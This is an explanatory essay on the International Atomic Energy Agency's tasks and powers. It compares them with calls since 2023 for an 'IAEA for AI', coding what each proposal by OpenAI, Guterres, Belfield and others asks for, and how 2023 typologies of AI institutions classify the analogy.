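# Why proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are classified in different ways

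## What the International Atomic Energy Agency does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Since 2023 many people have called for an "IAEA for AI", an international body for artificial intelligence modelled on the IAEA. Researchers who sort such proposals into categories disagree about where the IAEA analogy belongs. They have variously classed it as a "governance organization", an enforcement body, a monitoring regime, and an agency that both spreads a technology and guards against its misuse. They differ partly because the IAEA performs several tasks, under legal instruments of very different force, and did not have all of those tasks from the start.

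### The Statute

The agency's founding treaty, the Statute (IAEA, 1956), came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II says the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that the assistance it gives or supervises does not further any military purpose. The term "dual mandate" refers to these two duties, to promote a technology and to guard against its misuse. The duty to promote extends to the whole world, while the duty to guard covers only assistance that involves the agency.

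Article III then lists seven things the agency may do. Four are promotion, meaning they spread a technology and its benefits: assisting research and acting as a broker between members, providing materials and equipment, fostering the exchange of information, and training scientists. One clause authorises safeguards, another authorises safety standards, and the last lets the agency acquire the plant and equipment its other work requires. Nothing in the list obliges a state to accept an inspector. Safeguards apply to the agency's own projects, and to other activities only when the states concerned ask for them.

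Two bodies of member states govern the agency. Every member has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The smaller Board of Governors runs the agency's affairs and makes most decisions by simple majority. A Director General heads the staff.

### Six tasks and whom they bind

Technical cooperation carries out the promotional half of the agency's mandate. A member planning a peaceful nuclear project can ask the agency for materials, equipment or services. The Board then considers, among other things, whether the project is feasible, whether its safety plans are adequate, whether the state could get the means elsewhere, and the special needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves, Article XI requires the state to sign an agreement promising not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept safeguards on the project. According to the IAEA, recipients must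 also undertake to apply the agency's safety standards to the assisted operations. These obligations are contractual and bind only states that request and receive assistance.

Safety standards are rules and guidance for preventing accidents. They are separate from safeguards and do not concern weapons. Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes three tiers: Safety Fundamentals give the principles, Safety Requirements give the conditions that operators and regulators must meet, and Safety Guides give the recommended practice. The agency's staff write the drafts, five specialist committees review them, member states comment, and a Commission on Safety Standards endorses the result. The standards, including the Requirements, apply to the agency's own operations and to the help it gives, but other countries choose whether to adopt them. Many do. In *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*,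 Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes benchmarking a review of its own principles against them.

Some safety law binds states, but only those that choose to join the separate treaties containing it. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) calls the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety the cornerstone. The Convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and works by peer review. Every three years, the parties report on how they have carried out their obligations and question one another about their reports.

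Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, reporting and inspection for detecting diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard design for states that have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as non-nuclear-weapon states. The state divides its nuclear sites into areas and keeps a ledger for each. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and other removals, gives the amount that should be there. Inspectors audit the ledgers, take their own measurements, and use seals and surveillance to monitor material between visits. Their technical conclusion for each area is the amount of "material unaccounted for", with its margin of error.

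Safeguards aim at the "timely detection" of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. They are therefore a form of monitoring, also called "verification", which means collecting and checking evidence on whether a state or company keeps its commitments. Article III of the NPT obliges only the parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations.

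Article III of the Statute has no separate clause on nuclear security, the protection of material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The closest provision, in Article IX, covers guarding the stocks that the agency itself holds. The agency's role towards states is mostly advisory. Governments can write to the Director General to commit to following the guidance in its Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, published in 2001 and revised in 2003, but this commitment is political and not legally binding. Binding duties come from treaties such as the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism, one of the agreements in VERTIC's *International agreements on nuclear weapons and material*.

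After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted two conventions that gave the agency a role in emergencies. Under the first, if an accident could send radioactive material across a border, a party must notify the states that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and give the accident's time, exact location and nature. Under the second, a party that is asked for assistance must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decline. In March 2026, after military strikes in Iran, the IAEA (2026) reported that it was concentrating on possible radiological emergencies.

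The fuel bank is the newest and most unusual of the six tasks. It is a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for ordinary reactor fuel, which the IAEA owns and controls at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The bank became operational on 17 October 2019. The money came from outside the agency's regular budget. The Arms Control Association traces the idea to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation that pledged $50 million in 2006 on condition that others contribute $100 million. Five governments and the European Union provided that amount.

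A state may draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA also requires the state to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a recent finding that it has diverted no declared material, and no safeguards issue pending before the Board. The state must pay the full cost of restocking, and it may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent. Supporters hoped that a guaranteed supply would give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make weapons material. The bank thus promotes nuclear energy with the aim of limiting proliferation, and only states with a clean inspection record can use it. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the host plant reported that nobody had yet asked for any of the uranium.

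### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report a state's breach of a safeguards agreement to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports the finding to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. Under the 1972 model agreement, the Board may also report a finding that the agency cannot verify that all material is still in peaceful use, even without proof of diversion.

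North Korea's case shows both routes in operation. The country joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material, and inspectors began taking samples. North Korea said that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), by July the samples were inconsistent with this claim. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. North Korea might have had grams or kilograms more plutonium than it had declared.

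The agency wanted to examine two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold nuclear waste. According to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, American satellite images had revealed both sites, and someone had planted trees to disguise them. North Korea replied that they were military sites and refused to let the agency in. On 9 February 1993 the Director General formally requested access under a clause that allows special inspections when the information a state provides is inadequate. The Board backed the request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

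On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council. North Korea's refusal to let inspectors look was enough for the Board to act, without a finding that the country had built a bomb or even diverted plutonium.

The Security Council responded mildly. On 11 May it called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining. A year later North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that made it almost impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history. On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States proposed sanctions in the Security Council, but a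 bilateral deal ended the crisis that October. North Korea froze its programme in return for two power reactors and supplies of oil, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In the agency's official history, Fischer faulted the Security Council for its reluctance to act on violations the agency had reported. The Board later sent the cases of Iran and Syria to the Security Council too.

A small part of the Statute deals with enforcement, meaning penalties or restrictions for those who break a commitment. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance from the agency or from other members and call for the return of materials and equipment already supplied. The General Conference may also suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member, but only if the state is a persistent violator, the Board recommends suspension, and a two-thirds majority approves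 it.

The agency has no other penalties. It cannot levy fines, restrict trade or use force, and its Statute describes the Security Council as the organ with the main responsibility for peace and security. Each of the agency's penalties withdraws something that it or its members had provided. These penalties most affect states that depend on outside help, and hardly affect a state like North Korea, which had built its plutonium-producing reactor itself and was prepared to leave.

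### Powers added since 1957

When the IAEA opened in 1957, its Statute permitted safeguards, but the agency had no procedures for applying them. Its Board approved the first set, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), on 31 January 1961. These rules covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, the material in those reactors, and some small research facilities, but not large power stations. They bound a state only after it had signed a specific agreement containing them. The IAEA extended the system to large reactors in 1964.

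A fuller version followed between 1965 and 1968, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it. Safeguards still applied to a project that the agency had assisted, a deal between states that had all asked for them, or whatever activities a state chose to submit. So a country could have one reactor under inspection and another nearby that no inspector had ever entered. The text also barred the agency from asking a state to stop building or running a nuclear plant, unless the Board explicitly decided otherwise.

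The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 (IAEA, *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, preamble). It changed the basis of the system by requiring states that joined without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. This greatly expanded coverage, but the prohibition became narrower. The Statute prohibits using assistance to further "any military purpose", while the 1972 model agreement prohibits only the use of material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Under the model agreement, a state may even take material out of safeguards for a military use that it has not promised to forgo, provided that it informs the agency and agrees arrangements with it.

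Iraq was able to run a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement, because inspectors concentrated on what the state had declared. The discovery of that programme, and the trouble with North Korea, led the IAEA's Board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. According to the IAEA, the protocol gave it legal authority it had lacked to pursue undeclared material and activities. A state has to accept the protocol separately from its safeguards agreement. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols in force. Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, according to the European Union's diplomatic service.

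The IAEA's role has therefore changed over time. In 1957 it was a promoter and broker that could attach conditions to its own help. By the early 1970s it was auditing the declared nuclear material of every state that had taken on the NPT's obligations and concluded a safeguards agreement. Since 1997 it has also been able to search consenting states for what they have not declared. A proposal to copy the IAEA could mean any of these versions, which differ most in how much inspection a state must accept.

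### Eight functions as a yardstick

Comparing the agency with proposals for AI requires a list of tasks that does not already assume a particular kind of institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight functions, single tasks that an international institution might perform, before grouping them into four institutional models. In the list, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Compute", one of the inputs to such systems, means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them. The table sets each function beside its nearest nuclear counterpart.

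| Function in Ho and colleagues | What it means for AI | Does the IAEA do this in the nuclear field? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Studying risks and ways to reduce them | Partly: it may assist members' research and circulates the results |
| Consensus-building | Shared understanding of opportunities and risks | Partly: its standards express agreement on what counts as safe |
| Developing frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | No: it assists members' projects and builds no reactors of its own |
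| Distributing access | Access to systems, plus education and infrastructure | Yes: technical cooperation, training, the fuel bank |
| Setting standards | Guidelines for development, use and regulation | Yes: safety standards, optional for most purposes |
| Supporting implementation | Help with putting standards into practice | Yes: advisory reviews and help with drafting laws |
| Monitoring compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Yes: safeguards, though it issues no licences |
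| Controlling inputs | Managing or monitoring models, compute, data and other ingredients | Partly: it accounts for nuclear material, but states keep control of their own |

The entries marked "partly" are debatable, especially the last. Ho and colleagues define control of inputs as managing or monitoring them, and IAEA inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium, which are inputs. On a generous reading, safeguards therefore belong in two rows of the table. On a strict reading, control means deciding who gets the material, and only the fuel bank and the agency's own supply projects would count.

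Some of the agency's work, such as accident notification and enforcement, has no obvious row in the list. Ho and colleagues head the second half of the list "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", but they describe the list as non-exhaustive, and none of its eight functions is enforcement. An analyst who classes the IAEA as an enforcement body is therefore using a category from outside the list. A ninth row for enforcement would list the agency's suspension of aid, recall of equipment and removal of membership rights.

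## What proposals for an "IAEA for AI" ask for

Most calls for an "IAEA for AI" run to a sentence or two, and few of the people who make them say which of the agency's tasks they want to copy. The coding below covers the eight functions that Ho and colleagues listed, plus enforcement, which is not on their list. A function is "stated" if the speaker explicitly gives it to the proposed body. It is "implied" if the plan could not work without it and the speaker assigns it to nobody else. Otherwise it is "absent".

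Naming the IAEA does not by itself count as asking for any of the eight functions. The agency performs at least part of seven of them, so if the name counted, every proposal would appear to ask for nearly all the functions, and the proposals would look alike.

### The calls of 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023 by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, contains three ideas for managing superintelligence, meaning future AI systems that would outdo human experts in most fields. The first is coordination among the leading developers, through either a joint project set up by governments or an agreed cap on yearly growth in AI capability. The second is an "IAEA for AI". The third is technical research on making such systems safe, which they said OpenAI and others were already doing.

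A proposal for "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" came in between. This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely developers deploy a system, and set how secure it must be. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

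The three explicitly call for monitoring. Setting standards is implied, because somebody has to write the standards that the authority tests against, but they do not say who. They add that tracking compute and energy use would help make the idea workable, without saying who would do it, so control of inputs is also implied.

Enforcement is harder to code. A power to restrict deployment is enforcement if the authority uses it against a developer that has failed a test, but ordinary regulation if it applies to everyone above the threshold. OpenAI's wording allows both readings, so enforcement can be coded as "implied" at most. Either way, the power goes beyond the IAEA's, whose early safeguards rules generally barred it even from asking a state to stop running a nuclear plant.

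The proposed authority would have no role in promoting AI. It would not train people, share systems or help poorer countries, although four of the seven tasks in the IAEA's Statute are of this kind. OpenAI wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

Three weeks later, on 12 June, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters in New York that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy [sic] is today" (China Daily, 2023). The words "is today" matter because the IAEA had far greater powers of inspection in 2023 than when it was founded in 1957.

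Guterres did not say in that sentence what the body would do, but reporters did. China Daily described the idea as a "watchdog body". Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*, a story from the German agency dpa, called it a "regulatory authority". A watchdog observes and reports, while a regulator makes rules that others must follow, so a researcher working from press coverage could have given the same remark two different labels within a day. Ghana News Agency also reported Guterres's caveat that he could not set up such a body without the member states.

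Guterres was more specific on 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments and has no inspectors.

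The entity Guterres proposed would help countries get the most out of AI and reduce its risks. It would also "establish and administer" internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance. He thus states monitoring explicitly, but only implies consensus-building, access and standards. He also implies support for implementation, since he went on to complain of a large skills gap in governments. Nothing in the passage suggests a penalty. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had wanted an authority that could restrain developers, whereas Guterres wanted one that would first of all serve states. Monitoring is the only function stated in both proposals.

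New supporters took up the idea in 2023, including Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, who proposed an International Agency for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists academics, companies, states and the Pope among the early supporters, along with The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures. The idea is older than mid-2023, the date Belfield gives for it. The legal scholar Reinmar Nindler adapted the mission statement in the IAEA's Statute to AI in 2019, and Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar, proposed an agency on the same model in 2021.

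### The calls of 2026

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the idea repeatedly in 2026, and what he proposed changed each time. The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* quotes him as telling a summit in New Delhi in February that the world may need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI". He wanted it to be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives almost the same words and adds that he warned against centralising AI in one company or country.

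This version omits the inspections, audits and thresholds proposed in 2023. The only function it implies is some consensus-building, since it mentions coordination. The IAEA is an odd model for speed, because it took seven years to extend its safeguards to large reactors. Altman's words could refer to the agency's role in emergencies, which dates from after Chernobyl, or they could mean that the rules for AI should be easier to change than nuclear ones.

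In May, The Express Tribune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported a global AI governance body under American leadership, with China as a member. On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. One purpose would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This power is far more intrusive than anything in the Delhi speech. Altman and Pachocki did not mention the IAEA.

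The IAEA came up again on 1 July, when Altman wrote in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He cited global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models.

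Conditional access was a new element in OpenAI's use of the analogy. The agency it proposed in 2023 had nothing to distribute, but this one would distribute access that depended on good behaviour. That is close to how the IAEA started out, as a broker that attached conditions to its own help. SiliconANGLE, though, describes the IAEA as founded in 1957 to police civilian nuclear energy, although the agency had no procedures for doing so at the time. The outlet also calls enforcement the open question, because inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, whereas outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. It reports that analysts at the Brookings Institution wanted the G7 governments to accept the industry's offer of help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

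Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reports that on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, OpenAI called on the United States to lead a coalition that would coordinate global AI standards. A month later, 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, relayed a report by The Information that Altman had told OpenAI's staff about three possible paths for AI. The first, stricter than the September proposal, was an international organisation like the IAEA that would enforce AI safety standards. The second was to merge the big laboratories or pool their output, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, a single company would dominate computing power and destroy its rivals' chips. Altman favoured the first, called the third obviously bad, and told staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which path to push for.

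The word "enforcing" may be inexact. Two unnamed people relayed the remark to The Information, whose report was then rendered in Chinese, and the Chinese verb, 执行, can also mean to carry out or implement. Most typologies would label a body that implements standards differently from one that punishes those who break them.

Some of this variety may arise because a conference speech leaves less room for detail than a blog post, and Altman may have had a single design in mind throughout. But he described, in turn, an inspectorate that can restrict deployment, a coordinating office, a forum that distributes technology, and an enforcer of standards. OpenAI did not invoke the IAEA when it made its most drastic suggestion of that summer, slowing development. Even within one company, then, the name is a poor guide to what the agency would do.

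Two statements by United Nations figures that autumn resemble calls for an "IAEA for AI" but don't ask for one. In September, the news agency AFP reported on Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated for Secretary-General. Digital Journal ran the story as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A Lithuanian version in Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), gives more of the interview. A-Baki told AFP that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, that humanity's most urgent tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI, and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement.

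A-Baki mentions no agency in the story. Her comparison to nuclear weapons is also a misleading sign that she means something like the IAEA, because IAEA safeguards monitor nuclear material in peaceful use. The comparison could as easily suggest a disarmament treaty between the great powers.

The other statement came from Guterres, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) summarises it as a call for a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he asked for independent oversight, a shared understanding of emerging risks, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Xinhua's report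 does not mention the IAEA, which he had cited twice in 2023.

The resemblance to the IAEA is still close. Independent evaluation is a form of monitoring, and states already share news of nuclear accidents through the IAEA. Others at the summit wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. This is a form of promotion, also an IAEA task. Judged by tasks, what Barbados produced is closer to the IAEA than what Altman's speech in New Delhi produced.

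### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield complained that enthusiasts for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023 had offered no substantive proposal, and proposed an International AI Agency (IAIA). It would have the three main tasks that Belfield attributes to the IAEA: developing standards, carrying out monitoring and inspections, and promoting research, access and the sharing of benefits.

Its mission statement reworks Article II of the IAEA's Statute, much as Nindler's did. The IAIA would "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of frontier AI to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way. The first half nearly copies the Statute, but the second extends the safeguarding duty from assistance the agency itself provides to all frontier AI, and drops the reference to military purposes. Such an agency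 could not object to a military system as such, provided that its developers built it safely and kept it secure.

The agency would grow in five phases. Government AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test new models, would first evaluate the 2025 generation of models. They would then develop ways to share data and run joint tests. Next, governments would use the international AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and align their national rules. Belfield calls the outcome "safeguards", although its content (risk assessments, information security and testing rules) looks more like the IAEA's safety standards.

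Light monitoring begins in the fourth phase. Officials check whether companies have published the policies they promised, and compare these with national rules and the findings of independent testers. They also test cryptographic methods for monitoring chips remotely without revealing what the chips are computing. Inspectors enter data centres only in the last phase. Belfield would limit them to the largest data centres, and suggests that they might examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering, to protect trade secrets. Full IAEA-style inspection is a distant aim. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not adopt its own model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

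Belfield's proposal has no phase for sharing benefits. Belfield mentions training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good, and notes French plans for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest. But all the detail is about standards and checks, whereas the original IAEA Statute gave more space to sharing benefits.

The penalty would come from a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", which Belfield likens to the NPT, rather than from the agency itself. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the IAIA had not found compliant. Belfield expects this to hurt because chips go out of date within months or years, so a stockpile would not be useful for long. A state that returned to compliance could buy chips again. The agreement would affect fewer than 1 per cent of high-end chips and would need the active support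 of only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would build on the American export controls of October 2022, which had already made access to such chips a matter of foreign policy.

A third body, a partnership of companies and allied governments led by the United States, would develop frontier AI itself. Belfield thus divides among three institutions functions that others might combine in one. The proposal's classification therefore depends on whether a coder considers only the IAIA, which has no enforcement role, or the whole package, which includes a trade embargo.

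Belfield acknowledges that the first version of the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of rivalry, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to the chip controls. By contrast, Belfield counts 178 of the 193 UN members in the IAEA. The proposal also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If developers learned to train the best systems with far less compute, or across many scattered sites, the agency would have much less to monitor and exporters would have much less to withhold.

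### The proposals side by side

The table applies the coding to each text. Any function missing from a row is absent from that proposal.

| Proposal | Names the IAEA as a model? | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Yes | Monitoring compliance | Setting standards; controlling inputs; enforcement |
| Guterres to reporters, June 2023 | Yes | None | None |
| Guterres to the Security Council, July 2023 | Yes, with two others | Monitoring compliance | Consensus-building; distributing access; setting standards; supporting implementation |
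| Belfield, 2024 | Yes | Distributing access; setting standards; monitoring compliance | Safety research; consensus-building; supporting implementation; controlling inputs |
| Altman in New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | None | Consensus-building |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | No | None | Consensus-building; setting standards; monitoring compliance |
| Altman in the *Financial Times*, July 2026 | Yes, with two others | Consensus-building; distributing access; setting standards | Safety research; monitoring compliance; controlling inputs; enforcement |
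| A-Baki, September 2026 | No | None | None |
| Altman to staff, October 2026 | Yes | Enforcement | Setting standards; monitoring compliance |
| Guterres in Barbados, November 2026 | No | Consensus-building; monitoring compliance | Setting standards |

Seven of the ten texts name the IAEA. Monitoring and standard-setting each appear in five of those seven, stated or implied, and are missing only from the two briefest. Access, the closest equivalent to the promotional half of the IAEA's mandate, appears in three. Enforcement also appears in three, but only the second-hand report of Altman's talk to his staff states it explicitly. Nobody asks the agency to build frontier AI, which fits the analogy because the IAEA builds no reactors of its own. Belfield and Altman both treat a joint developer as a different institution.

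Four of the seven proposals come from OpenAI or its chief executive and two from Guterres, so the counts reflect the views of a few prominent sources. Several cells in the table are also debatable. Belfield's agency would check chips inside data centres while exporting states decided who may buy them, which could count as control of inputs, monitoring or both. A stricter coder might discard the implied column, leaving two of the seven proposals with no entries.

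### What the short calls leave open

The short calls for an agency do not make clear whom it would inspect. The IAEA makes agreements with states and then inspects particular sites. In 2023, OpenAI referred to "efforts" above a threshold, which might mean companies, government laboratories or military programmes. The forum Altman proposed in July 2026 would govern "the labs", but nations would also follow its rules and receive its technology. Guterres told the Security Council whom his proposed entity would help, but not whom it would monitor. Belfield would have the agency inspect the five to ten largest companies, and in particular the biggest clusters of chips.

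The trigger for an inspection is just as vague. OpenAI's threshold could be based on capability or compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but Belfield notes that people often discover what a system can do only after they have trained or even released it. Belfield therefore prefers compute as a stand-in for risk, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a training run) that would rise over time. Belfield saw this figure emerging as a standard in 2024. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only small reactors, whereas an AI agency with a threshold would cover only the largest projects.

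The short calls include almost nothing about what happens after a breach. OpenAI mentions restrictions on deployment but no procedure for imposing them. Altman's forum could presumably withhold its technology, though he promises only that those who follow the rules would get access. Guterres was addressing the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA reports violations, but he did not suggest that an AI agency should report violations there too.

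When the IAEA's Board reports a state to the Security Council, the Council has to decide what to do each time, and it did little about North Korea. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the penalty is decided in advance and is an export ban. But a ban works only on countries that import, and the scheme has no obvious answer to a breach by the United States, which leads the group that would withhold exports. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement might be criticised, like the NPT, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

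The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 had no benefits to distribute. Guterres envisaged benefits for all countries, and Altman for those that participate and comply. The first approach treats access as a form of aid and the second as a reward. The IAEA combines the two, because its Board considers the needs of poorer regions and also requires a safeguards agreement for the project. None of the AI proposals, including Belfield's, has a rule for choosing between two countries that want the same chips.

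### Similar tasks under another name

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation (IAIO). Belfield calls it the most similar substantive proposal to the IAIA, but it is based on different organisations: ICAO, the civil aviation body that Guterres had also cited; the International Maritime Organization, which does comparable work for shipping; and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A researcher who sorts proposals by precedent would therefore classify the IAIO and the IAIA separately.

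A classification by function would put the IAIO and the IAIA close together. Both need international standards to certify or inspect against, and both monitor compliance. According to Belfield, they differ mainly in what they monitor. The IAIO would certify jurisdictions by checking whether a country's own rules and regulators are good enough, and would leave those regulators to deal with companies. The IAIA would monitor projects, meaning firms and their computing clusters, and might send in its own inspectors.

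Suppose a company starts a huge training run without the required risk assessment. The IAIO would ask why the national regulator had missed it and whether the country still deserved its certificate. The IAIA might detect the data centre directly. The two bodies would differ in staff, access and intrusion, and governments would care about that a good deal, but Belfield calls the difference a matter of degree.

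Belfield's own design supports this. A state could import advanced chips only if the IAIA had certified its system of frontier regulation, which amounts to certifying the jurisdiction. The IAEA also works at both levels, since it audits a state's own ledgers and inspects individual sites. It therefore falls somewhere between the two designs on the one point where Belfield separates them.

Belfield also notes that the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies have no non-proliferation regime behind them, while the IAEA has the NPT. This is true of the precedents but does little to distinguish the proposed designs, because chip-exporting states could make their sales depend on an IAIO certificate as easily as on an IAIA one. The IAEA itself worked without the NPT for more than a decade, so a body can resemble the IAEA without such a regime.

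The IAEA's dual mandate is a better reason for Belfield's choice of name, because Belfield makes access and benefit-sharing one of the IAIA's three tasks, while certifying a jurisdiction carries no duty to spread the technology. But a body that shares access need not be modelled on the IAEA alone. Altman's forum of July 2026 would also distribute access, and he cited aviation rules, financial standards and the IAEA together as its models.

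## How the two main typologies of 2023 classify the analogy

Two papers published in 2023 tried to organize the calls for new AI institutions with typologies, which sort institutions or proposals into a few categories. In July, Ho and colleagues grouped the eight functions used above for comparison into four kinds of institution. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed other people's proposals and identified seven kinds. The IAEA, or some part of it, appears under two of Ho and colleagues' four categories and four of Maas and Villalobos's seven.

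### Four institutions built from eight functions

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, started with problems and considered institutions last. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) sets out the questions in order: which benefits and risks need international management, which functions these require, and which organisations could best provide them. Ho called comparisons with civil aviation, particle physics and the IAEA "a useful start", but wrote that AI would be unlike any of those technologies.

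The paper contains a grid that marks each of the eight functions as a yes, a no or a maybe for four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks. Setting standards gets a yes for both safety and harmonised regulation. Monitoring compliance gets a maybe for safety and a yes only for geopolitical risks, where Ho and colleagues expect competition to discourage states from regulating AI adequately.

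They then grouped the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An AI Safety Project would carry out technical research and be modeled on CERN. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries implement them, and possibly monitor compliance. Control of inputs, the last of the eight functions, is not clearly assigned to any of the four institutions. It appears among the rulemaking functions in the grid, but not in the description of the Governance Organization.

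### The IAEA as a precedent for two of the four

A precedent here is an existing or past institution that someone names as the model for a new one. Ho and colleagues name three precedents for the Governance Organization: the IAEA, the civil aviation body ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which deals with money laundering.

The IAEA differs from the aviation and money-laundering bodies. According to the paper, those two monitor jurisdictions by checking whether a country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. IAEA inspectors also measure uranium and plutonium at particular sites. The IAEA's safety standards and advisory reviews more closely resemble the other two bodies' work. But when Ho and colleagues give examples of organisations that set standards and help countries implement them, they list the money-laundering body, ICAO and the International Telecommunication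 Union, and omit the IAEA.

The paper mentions the IAEA when it discusses the most intrusive kind of monitoring. In the least intrusive kind, states or developers report on themselves, as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Monitoring of jurisdictions is more intrusive. For the most intrusive kind, the paper notes that some observers have asked whether the world might need to detect and inspect large data centres, which would be "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". This is a weak claim, because the paper attributes the question to others, treats the need as hypothetical and calls the analogy partial.

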